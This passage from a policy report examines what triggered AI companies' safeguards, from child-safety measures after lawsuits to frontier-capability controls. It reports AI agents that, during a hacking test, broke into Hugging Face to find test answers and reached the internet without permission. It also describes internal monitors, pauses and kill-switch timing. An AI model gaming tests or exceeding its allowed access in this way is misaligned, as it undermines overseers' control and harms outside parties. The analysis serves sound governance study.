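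Legal and political pressure grew in 2025. In May a federal judge refused to dismiss Garcia's case, rejecting for now the argument that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Section 230, which had protected social networks from many lawsuits, is a weaker defence for a chatbot maker because no other user wrote the chatbot's words. In September the FTC ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they protected children from chatbots. On 28 October two US senators announced a bill to ban AI companions for minors.

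The next day Character.AI said it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots*). The ban took effect on 25 November. The safeguard was costly for the company because about 10% of the app's 20 million users were under 18 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Those users could still use some other features.

Character.AI said it introduced the ban because of news reports and questions from regulators. It did not mention the lawsuits, but a company defending itself in court has an obvious reason to leave them out. The ban itself carried little legal risk, because American courts generally don't accept a later fix as proof of earlier negligence. The timing also suggests that the regulators had more influence than the lawsuits, since the ban came seven weeks after the FTC's orders and a year after Garcia sued. But Garcia and other parents had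 testified to the Senate in September, so the deaths and the lawsuits had helped to bring the regulators in. Character.AI and Google settled with Garcia in January 2026.

It is less clear how much the ban protected teenagers. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would check ages. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a bioethicist at the University of California, Berkeley warned that teenagers who lost an AI companion too suddenly might harm themselves.

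### OpenAI after the Raine lawsuit

On 26 August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide. OpenAI said the same day that it would introduce parental controls, and launched them 34 days later. OpenAI's *Einführung von Kindersicherungen* (2025) explains how they work. A parent invites a teenager to link their accounts, and the teenager has to accept. The parent can then set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable or turn off features such as voice and memory. If the system detects signs that the teenager may be thinking of self-harm, trained staff review the case and may alert the parent.

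Linking the accounts also turns on stricter content filters, but this relies on families choosing to link them. Snapchat's parental controls had almost no users because they also relied on families to opt in. To address this, OpenAI began estimating each user's age from how they use ChatGPT and applying the teenage settings automatically in January 2026, about five months after the lawsuit.

The Raines' lawsuit very likely prompted OpenAI to add parental controls. OpenAI had added reminders to take breaks a few weeks earlier, so it was already working on some protections, but it had not announced parental controls before the suit.

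Age prediction has at least two other plausible causes. One is pressure from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could have blocked OpenAI's plan to restructure itself as a more conventional company. They wrote to OpenAI about the deaths in early September 2025, and OpenAI names both as advisers on its parental controls. The other is commercial. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would relax its limits for adults and allow erotica for those who verified their age, a plan it later postponed. To relax limits only for adults, OpenAI would need to know which users were adults.

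Some users objected when OpenAI introduced a safeguard that moved sensitive conversations to a different model. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting parental controls starting today* describes complaints from users, including paying subscribers, that the replacement was worse. In August 2025 similar complaints had persuaded OpenAI to bring back GPT-4o within days of retiring it, although critics blamed that model's flattery for feeding users' delusions.

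On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* says that anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17, or whom its system estimates to be under 18, is placed in the new version automatically. Much of it repackaged existing tools. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Launches ‘ChatGPT for Teens’ With New Youth Safety Protections* (2026) mentions a reminder to take a break after 90 minutes of use within three hours, and stronger measures to stop ChatGPT from expressing personal feelings. The states' trial against Meta opened the same day, but the date also suited the start of the school year.

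### Meta's rules and Grok's images

On 14 August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the rules were genuine and said it had removed the passages allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about them. A senator opened an investigation the next day, and 44 attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies. Two weeks after the report, Meta said it was training its chatbots not to discuss self-harm or romance with teenagers.

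The rules had been internal, so the report very likely triggered the first changes. In January 2026 Meta went further, saying it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters everywhere until it had a new version. By then New Mexico's case against Meta was about to go to trial, which gave the company another reason to act.

Elon Musk's company xAI resisted for longer. In early January 2026, people were using its chatbot, Grok, to turn photos of women and children into sexualised images and post them on X. The company at first answered journalists' questions only with the automatic reply "legacy media lies", according to Associated Press' *X says Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, is blocked from undressing images* (2026). It then limited image tools on X to paying subscribers.

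Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and California announced its own on 14 January. That evening X said it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. According to a statement quoted by DW, X blocked Grok from generating new images of that kind only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". That wording is good evidence that legal risk determined how far the safeguard went. TechSpot soon reported that people could easily get around the new limits.

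### When should a chatbot company call the police?

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police but decided that the conversations did not show "credible and imminent planning". The killer then opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

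Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI and warned that they would legislate if it did not act quickly, according to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026). Two days after the meeting, the company's vice-president of global policy, Ann O'Leary (2026), replied by promising a direct contact for Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and help from local services for distressed users.

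The most important change came earlier. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had loosened its criteria for alerting the police "several months ago", so that a user no longer had to reveal the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. If that date is right, the shooting can't have triggered that change. The publicity over the Raine lawsuit is one possible cause, but O'Leary mentioned only advice from experts. The shooting and the ministers' threat clearly triggered the new commitments, though OpenAI had yet to carry out most of them when she made them.

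OpenAI published a fuller account of its policy in April. In July it began telling parents if it banned their linked teenager's account for violent activity. The company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but it gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals prevented anything or how many sent police to someone who was writing fiction.

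Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, argued that more reporting to the police also means more surveillance of private conversations, so governments should start by making companies disclose their criteria and publish yearly figures. OpenAI plans to publish the first of its twice-yearly safety reports in early 2027.

On 30 October 2026 OpenAI announced further limits. ChatGPT will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks, and teenagers less detail about weapons, even in harmless conversations. It will also end conversations in which someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may suspend the account if that keeps happening.

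Three weeks earlier, a research institute run by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had rated ChatGPT for Teens an "Unacceptable Risk". Its main complaint was that parents received no alerts about conversations on suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Tightens ChatGPT Weapons Rules for Teens and Adds Violence Safeguards* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings, saying much of the testing may have ended before the controls were fully active. The October limits deal with violence, so they are more closely related to the lawsuits over shootings than to this complaint.

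### The lawsuits of 2026

In March 2026 a father sued Google, alleging that Gemini had encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to kill himself. Google replied that Gemini had referred the son to a crisis line several times, according to Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does*.

OpenAI faces many more. Axios counted a dozen lawsuits against it in August over deaths, mental distress and danger to the public. The number then rose quickly:

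- In early September, 30 witnesses to the Tumbler Ridge shooting sued in California, where seven victims' families already had cases. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)), and the province later sued too.
- On 14 October eight states sued, and four people brought private claims. Florida had sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, suggest that August's settlement with Meta had whetted the attorneys general's appetite.
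- On 17 November Oregon sued for at least $2 billion.

OpenAI is contesting the cases over shootings. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that the company wants those claims heard in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. In a case over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a court that it could not have known what the killer planned and had no duty to warn anyone (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, Law360). That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the killer's account and banned it. Closer monitoring makes users' crimes more foreseeable, so it can increase a company's legal risk unless the company also acts on what it finds.

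The states have an easier case to make because they mainly accuse OpenAI of telling parents that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They can rely on consumer protection law and may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in the state had led to its lawsuit (OPB, *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens*, 2026). Oregon also argues that teenagers can easily bypass the protections in ChatGPT for Teens. Advertising a weak safeguard can therefore give a state new grounds to sue.

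### Comparing the cases

The table places each safeguard on the five-step scale and rates the evidence for its trigger.

| Trigger | Safeguard | Lag | Step | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay's racist posts, March 2016 | Chatbot withdrawn | Under a day | 4 | Strong |
| Roose's column on Bing, February 2023 | Conversations capped, then mostly uncapped | 1 day | 4 | Fairly strong |
| Italian order, March 2023 | Age question, form to object to training | 4 weeks | 2 and 3 | Strong |
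| Outcry over Gemini's pictures, February 2024 | Images of people paused | Days | 4 | Strong |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Character.AI's limits on sexual chats with minors | Same day | 3 | Moderate |
| Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | Update withdrawn | 3 days | 4 | Strong |
| Reuters report on Meta's rules, August 2025 | Chatbots trained to avoid romance and self-harm with teenagers | 2 weeks to announcement | 3 | Strong |
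| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | ChatGPT parental controls, September 2025 | 5 weeks | 2 | Strong |
| Raine lawsuit, August 2025 | ChatGPT age prediction, January 2026 | 5 months | 3 | Moderate |
| FTC inquiry, September 2025 | Character.AI's open-ended chats closed to minors, November 2025 | 11 weeks | 4 | Moderate |
| Outcry and national bans over Grok, January 2026 | Limits on sexualised images | About 2 weeks | 4 | Strong |
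| Tumbler Ridge shooting and ministers' threat, February 2026 | Police contact in Canada, better detection of banned users | 16 days to promise | 3 | Strong |
| State lawsuits, October 2026 | ChatGPT's limits on violent content | 16 days to announcement | 3 and 4 | Weak |

AI companies moved faster than the social networks. Meta introduced Teen Accounts 11 months after the states sued, while OpenAI had parental controls ready in five weeks. One reason may be that a chatbot maker can change much of its product's behaviour by retraining the model or adding a filter. Safeguards may also lose chatbot companies less revenue, since infinite scroll brings in advertising money while conversations about suicide earn almost nothing.

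### State laws and rivals

LSE reports that Wood's second study of child-safety changes found some default protections on AI chatbots. Wood could not establish why the AI companies had made their changes. According to Posos Devrani, Wood suggests that American court cases over child suicides may have contributed, along with state laws that had passed or were under debate. British and European rules are a less likely cause, because some standalone chatbots may fall outside Britain's Online Safety Act, and the children's code contains nothing specific to AI.

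Judging by the dates, lawsuits did more than state laws to prompt at least the early changes. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine. California's also adds protections for minors and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. But to some extent the laws required what companies facing lawsuits had already done. Character.AI had introduced its crisis links and hourly reminders about a year before either law took effect, and OpenAI launched parental controls two weeks before California's governor signed that state's law.

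The threat of stricter laws may have mattered more. Neither state's law required Character.AI to stop its chatbots from talking to minors, but the Senate bill announced the day before the company's decision would have. But Axios reports that the White House also tried to stop a Utah bill that would have made AI developers disclose their plans for protecting children.

Some protections clearly didn't need a lawsuit. Google added extra filters when it opened its chatbot to teenagers in November 2023. Snap let parents switch off its chatbot in January 2024, three months after the ICO threatened to act against it. Anthropic allows only adult users, and in December 2025 it said it was developing a system to detect younger ones. If lawsuits were the main cause of protections, companies that nobody had sued should have done less than those that were sued. That comparison is imperfect, because the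 FTC's orders reached most of the large chatbot makers at once.

Rivals also seem to copy the cheaper protections. Meta announced parental controls for its AI characters 18 days after OpenAI launched its own, although Meta had been under pressure since the Reuters report. But rivals don't always follow. In July 2025, nine months after Garcia sued Character.AI, xAI launched a flirtatious animated companion called Ani.

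The stricter limits all came from companies under direct pressure. Several families were suing Character.AI when it barred minors from open-ended chats, Meta was weeks from a trial when it suspended its characters for teenagers, and xAI had lost access to two countries when it limited Grok. A lawsuit against a rival may lead a chatbot maker to add parental controls, but there is little sign that it can make the company turn users away.

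## What has made AI companies guard against dangerous capabilities and uncontrolled agents?

Many protections for chatbot users followed deaths and lawsuits, but frontier AI developers began guarding before any public disaster against more dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. They adopted most of the early safeguards because of their own test results. Controls on AI agents inside the companies had larger gaps, and OpenAI closed some of those gaps only after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

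### Rules written in advance

Anthropic published the first safety framework, a document that sets out which safeguards a developer will apply when a model reaches a given level of dangerous capability, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The same month, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks by February 2025.

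Governments probably affected when AI companies published their safety frameworks. Britain asked leading developers to describe their safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and OpenAI announced in its reply that the Preparedness Framework was coming. OpenAI (2025) cited the framework in an update on the promises it had made at the two summits. Those promises were voluntary, and a framework requires little of a company until a model reaches one of its thresholds, so publishing a framework is closer to making a statement than to adopting a safeguard. Many frameworks do include a demanding promise, however. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lists commitments to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready.

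When a company sets a threshold, it decides in advance what a test result will require. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main levels, High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a broad goal.

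Tests rarely give a clear answer, so much depends on what the company does when it is unsure. Suppose evaluators see a 30% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. The company doesn't have to apply safeguards if its policy requires them only when the model has probably crossed the threshold, but it does if the policy requires them unless the company can rule that out.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with filters that block help with making biological or chemical weapons, and with tighter security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It had not established that the model could give substantial help to someone trying to make such a weapon, but it added the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models. OpenAI announced stronger biological safeguards the next month, as its models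 approached the High level.

Anthropic had said since 2023 that it would add these protections if its tests produced this kind of result. That is strong evidence that the result led the company to add them, though outsiders have to trust its account of the tests.

In April 2026 Anthropic held back a finished model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release, citing a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found that the model's ability to exploit flaws had really jumped, to about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

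Anthropic released a safer version to the public that month. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes an Anthropic executive, Dianne Penn, calling the release "deliberately more conservative". Ordinary customers waited about two months, but Anthropic kept part of the restriction when it updated the model in November, still requiring organisations to apply for the version with fewer safeguards.

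### The responses to the Hugging Face break-in

The break-in happened during an internal test of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards. Looking for answers to the test, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems and used accounts at four other services. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

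Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. An OpenAI team noticed in late May that agents were reaching the internet without permission. The people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not understand how serious the problem was, and the tests resumed after some repairs.

The table lists OpenAI's main responses and the most likely trigger for each. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts.

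| Date in 2026 | Response | Most likely trigger |
|---|---|---|
| About 21 July | Research runs paused if models could run code or use tools with internet access | Break-in |
| 7 August | Work on Astra, an unreleased model, paused wherever it fell short of new security rules | Astra's test results |
| By 18 August | Reinforcement learning paused for two weeks on models meant for release, and the largest planned run put on hold | Both |
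| 18 August | Wider monitoring announced, along with a plan to rewrite the Preparedness Framework | Break-in for the monitoring, both for the rewrite |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and testing of the most capable models paused | An agent reaching the internet again |
| 23 October | Internet access ended for frontier models in training | The series of incidents |

The monitoring is the most expensive lasting change for which OpenAI has given a figure. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each fragment of text. They pass anything suspicious to AI investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most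 serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored, though this varies widely between tasks. That is much less than 20% of all the company's computing, but OpenAI has to supply it for as long as the monitors run.

The agents in the July test had no such monitoring. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says its new monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the investigation.

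The pauses didn't keep Astra off the market for long. OpenAI launched it in September, acknowledging that it met the Critical threshold. The company listed new protections, including tests a model must pass before employees can use it, and had said it would initially offer the most advanced hacking abilities only to a group of testers. It was also spending more on monitoring, but Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, reports concern that a technique that made Astra more efficient could make later agents harder to monitor.

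In November, OpenAI described what was still in force, in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) summarises the main points:

- OpenAI monitors all activity by its frontier research models, and all internal use of models with tools.
- Research models train without live internet access. If one gets online anyway, the system pauses the work automatically.
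- Once someone gives the order, OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds.
- A model must pass a safety review before employees can use it, and another before public release.

By OpenAI's own account, its controls had therefore become stricter since August. It is less clear that the company had rewritten its framework. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and that OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify this. In November, OpenAI was still rating new models as High or Critical.

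### Was the break-in the cause?

In August, OpenAI played down the connection between its safeguards and the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, quotes the company telling reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", although the incident had underscored their urgency. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) paraphrases this more mildly, saying the measures were not simply a reaction. The other cause was Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It also said Astra had played no part in the break-in.

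Astra's test results clearly explain some of the measures. The framework required safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and within a day of reaching its conclusion, OpenAI paused the Astra work that didn't meet its new rules. The results don't explain the earliest pause well, because it came more than two weeks before that conclusion. They also don't easily explain why the new monitoring covers every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had rated Sol only High, so the framework didn't require safeguards during its development, but Sol had taken part in the break-in.

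Some of the work had started earlier. *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures* (Tarre, 2026) describes a separate case in which OpenAI stopped its staff from using a new model after monitoring revealed behaviour that its tests had missed. OpenAI said it rebuilt the model's safeguards before restoring limited access in July. So the company was already willing to pause a model because of its own findings and already had a design for better monitoring.

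The best evidence that the break-in mattered is the difference between OpenAI's responses in May and September. In both months, the company found an agent on the internet without permission. The May discovery did not lead to a wider response. In September, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), OpenAI stopped the affected run and then paused training, testing and tool use for all its most capable models. The September models were more capable, which may explain part of the difference, but the company had also spent the summer explaining why it had missed the first signs.

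The break-in very likely triggered the July pause and the wider monitoring. Astra's results triggered the extra rules for Astra. The public record doesn't separate the two causes of the two-week pause, and OpenAI names both in its written accounts.

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe that could lead companies or governments to act. OpenAI accepted delays because of it, and these probably cost more than the investigation. Experts told Forlini that the computing alone for the investigation probably cost $4 million to $15 million, a small sum for OpenAI.

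### Did other developers change anything?

Other developers looked for similar problems and disclosed them, but they announced fewer costly changes. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found that its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) links to a report that three companies were affected. Meta disclosed a case in early August and attributed it to a mistake by an outside testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

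Anthropic did not pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that on 14 August the company published a 186-page report in which it concluded that it could keep developing its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there. Someone had accidentally given Anthropic's models internet access, so they had not broken out of a closed environment. The incident is therefore less alarming as evidence of what the models can do, but it was still a failure of the company's controls.

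METR reviewed Anthropic's claim of low risk in October and tentatively agreed, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less credit to the safeguards and thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Google reported in October that its Gemini 4 Argon model had not sabotaged safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit such behaviour. Google had been developing tests for hidden misbehaviour since at least 2025, so the report is weak evidence that the break-in changed its practice. According to Axios, all the frontier developers signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter is only a statement, though, and OpenAI is the only developer known to have paused training over the summer.

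Several developers found incidents of their own, so OpenAI can't be compared with firms that had none. Anthropic had similar failures and did not pause, which suggests that such failures alone are not enough to cause a pause. OpenAI faced a more serious break-in, an outside victim, and a model near its highest threshold within three weeks.

### What the new laws add

Two sets of rules now cover safety frameworks. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter asks them to assess severe risks, set the levels of risk at which they will act, and report serious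 incidents. Most of the large American developers signed the code, but Meta refused.

In 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained its foundation and included practices that went beyond the legal requirements. The *Frontier Governance Framework* adds that the Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on the amounts of computing power that determine which models the laws cover. OpenAI had its thresholds before either law, so the laws did not create them, but they probably made the documents more detailed. In California, a developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law.

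SB 53 lets each developer decide most of what it promises in its framework. A company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes and explains the change. The maximum penalty for one violation is also less than the low estimate of what OpenAI spent on computing to investigate the break-in.

On 16 November California sued OpenAI, arguing that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. According to EconoTimes, the state wants a court to order safeguards and counts at least 80 incidents in which agents escaped their testing environments. The warnings from May could help the state show that the attack was foreseeable.

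OpenAI published its account of its safeguards two days after the suit. The suit may have affected what the company chose to publish, but most of the measures were already in place. A court order would matter more later, by preventing OpenAI from dropping those safeguards to save computing power or catch up with a rival.

The break-in has also changed what OpenAI asks of governments. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cited the incident in calling for binding security requirements on all frontier developers. Such rules would burden OpenAI less than its rivals if it had already paid for the safeguards, but that doesn't make them a bad idea. Members of Congress responded with plans for an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

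### Resignations and public letters

Skilled researchers are hard to replace, so their departure could threaten a developer much as a commercial gatekeeper does. Several senior people had left OpenAI by August 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if OpenAI had not paused. His claim is plausible, but OpenAI did not give the risk of losing researchers as a reason for the pause, and nobody has published evidence of how many were ready to leave.

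Staff pressure has worked on a smaller matter, the terms OpenAI set for departing employees. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving the company could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised it. Within days OpenAI said it would drop those terms and release former employees from them. The change made it easier for former employees to warn the public, and it required little of OpenAI.

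Departures became more public in the autumn of 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit and called the company's culture "broken". In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a breach of trust over sensitive information. The three disputed this and said they feared that messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement. OpenAI said the dismissals had nothing to do with the researchers' safety concerns.

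These departures did not clearly lead to any safeguard at either company. OpenAI ended internet access in training two weeks after the dismissals, but the September incident explains that change better.

Public letters have an even weaker record. In March 2023 an open letter asked all developers to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including leading researchers, but no major developer stopped. In November 2026 more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". One of their complaints was that the company had abandoned its own commitment to pause.

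### Why Anthropic weakened its promise

Anthropic's original framework committed the company to pause training more powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. In February 2026, the company removed that unilateral commitment. In the new text, quoted by Axios, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe".

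The argument has some force. If a careful developer stops and a careless one takes the lead, the pause may reduce safety as well as the careful company's income. A global pause, which Anthropic called for in June, would avoid that problem. But any developer can use the same argument to avoid stopping, and has a financial interest in believing it.

OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025, when it revised its Preparedness Framework, that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Its leaders can also reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, though a board committee oversees their decisions. So a threshold can force a decision only while the company's leaders are willing to keep the rule.

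Competition evidently doesn't prevent a developer from pausing part of its work alone for two weeks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training while Anthropic carried on, at a time when both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI kept working on its products throughout and released Astra soon afterwards, so the pause was only a limited test of the claim that competition makes it impractical to stop alone. No frontier developer has yet stopped for long enough to lose its place to a rival.

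### The cryptography findings

A company that holds back loses less ground to a rival if the rival holds back too. By early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects banking, messages and software updates. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

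In a joint statement on 5 December, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and they did not announce a pause.

The findings are the most likely trigger for the restrictions, since the companies reported them to the government. The agency's request may have made the restrictions stricter, but the order of events inside the companies isn't public. Keeping a result secret is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up the research that produced it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supported careful disclosure but argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies.

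## How can this record be turned into a forecast?

The usual way to turn past cases into a probability is reference-class forecasting, which grew out of work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky in the 1970s. A forecaster picks a class of comparable cases, finds the base rate for that class, and only then adjusts for how the new case differs.

Kahneman illustrated why the order matters with a school textbook he helped write. His team guessed that it would need about two years. A colleague then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team finished eight years later. Its members knew a lot about their own plans but hadn't considered how other teams had fared. People who follow OpenAI or Anthropic closely can easily make the same mistake.

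### Choosing the class

The choice of class can change the answer enormously. About 5% of the entries in the AI Incident Database have a tagged response, or 5.8% if we count only incidents added since the editors began tagging. Richards and colleagues also published the make-up of the incidents with and without responses, which is enough to work out approximate rates for narrower classes:

| Class | Incidents | With a tagged response | Rate |
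|---|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 962 | 48 | 5% |
| Same organisation built and ran the system | About 433 | About 16 | 4% |
| Neither builder nor operator known | About 90 | About 14 | 15% |
| All incidents, counting only official statements the company volunteered | 962 | At most 5 | 0.5% |

An incident at a frontier AI developer usually belongs in the second row. Narrowing the class further barely changes the rate. In 174 incidents, a large technology company harmed users of a system it had both built and run. At most seven of these incidents had a tagged response. In three of the seven, the authorities held the company to account, for example under existing data law. Most of the other responses were minor, such as issuing a statement or temporarily switching off a feature. Richards and colleagues found no responses to incidents in which another business had deployed a large company's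 language model.

The narrowest useful class is incidents attributed to one named developer. The AI Incident Database lists those in which OpenAI both built and ran the system, and a researcher could record which ones led to a lasting change. The list includes the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, for which OpenAI denies liability, so the researcher would first have to decide whether an allegation is enough. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* gives no developer for almost half of reported incidents, so requiring a named developer would also exclude a lot of data. In the same tracker, OpenAI accounts for 14% of incidents involving the ten most frequently reported developers, more than any other company.

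Using the best-known OpenAI incidents instead would overstate how often incidents lead to changes, since people remember them partly because OpenAI had to respond. GPT-4o's flattery, Adam Raine's death, the Tumbler Ridge shooting and the Hugging Face break-in all led to changes, which would give a base rate of 100%.

The tags don't measure safeguards either, so it is better to start from the earlier estimate that companies visibly change something after roughly 10% to 25% of the incidents that reach the press. The rate for lasting, costly changes must be lower, and 6% is a reasonable figure for an example.

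### Adjusting the base rate

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 60 of 1,000 incidents led to a safeguard, and that some feature, such as a threat to cut off the company's payments, was present in 80% of those 60 and 10% of the other 940. The feature then appears in 48 incidents that led to a safeguard and 94 that didn't. If a new incident has the feature, the chance of a safeguard is 48 out of 142, or about 34%.

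The same calculation is quicker with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

new odds = old odds × (share of successes with the feature ÷ share of failures with it)

The old odds are 0.06 ÷ 0.94, or 0.064. The feature is eight times as common among the successes as among the failures, so the new odds are 8 × 0.064, or 0.51. That is a probability of 0.51 ÷ 1.51, again about 34%.

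Even with strong evidence, therefore, a safeguard is still less likely than not to be adopted when the base rate is this low. The same feature would raise the probability from a base rate of 1% to only 7%, but from a base rate of 20% to 67%.

Adjusting the odds is another way of narrowing the class. In the database, incidents with no known builder or operator make up 29% of those with a response and about 8% of those without one, a ratio of about 3.5. Multiplying the overall odds by 3.5 gives the 15% in the table.

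Finding a ratio to use is the hard part. In the earlier comparison of seven cases, outsiders could impose a serious loss in three of the four successes (Pornhub, Snap and Meta) and in one of the three weaker cases (T-Mobile), so the ratio of the two rates is 2.25. If we decide that T-Mobile's settlement was too small to be serious, the ratio becomes infinite. A forecaster who uses a ratio of eight should say that it is a judgement.

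Combining features is also risky. If a second feature were four times as common among successes as among failures, multiplying the odds again would raise the forecast from 34% to 67%. This is correct only if the two features occur independently among the successes and among the failures. Newspaper coverage and threats from legislators, for example, usually occur together. If the second feature always accompanied the first, it would add no information and the forecast should stay at 34%.

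### Eight conditions for a warning shot

People who want to halt the development of superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, have proposed eight conditions that a warning shot must meet to produce an effective response. They are mainly thinking of governments. Some of the conditions also help to predict what a company will do by itself:

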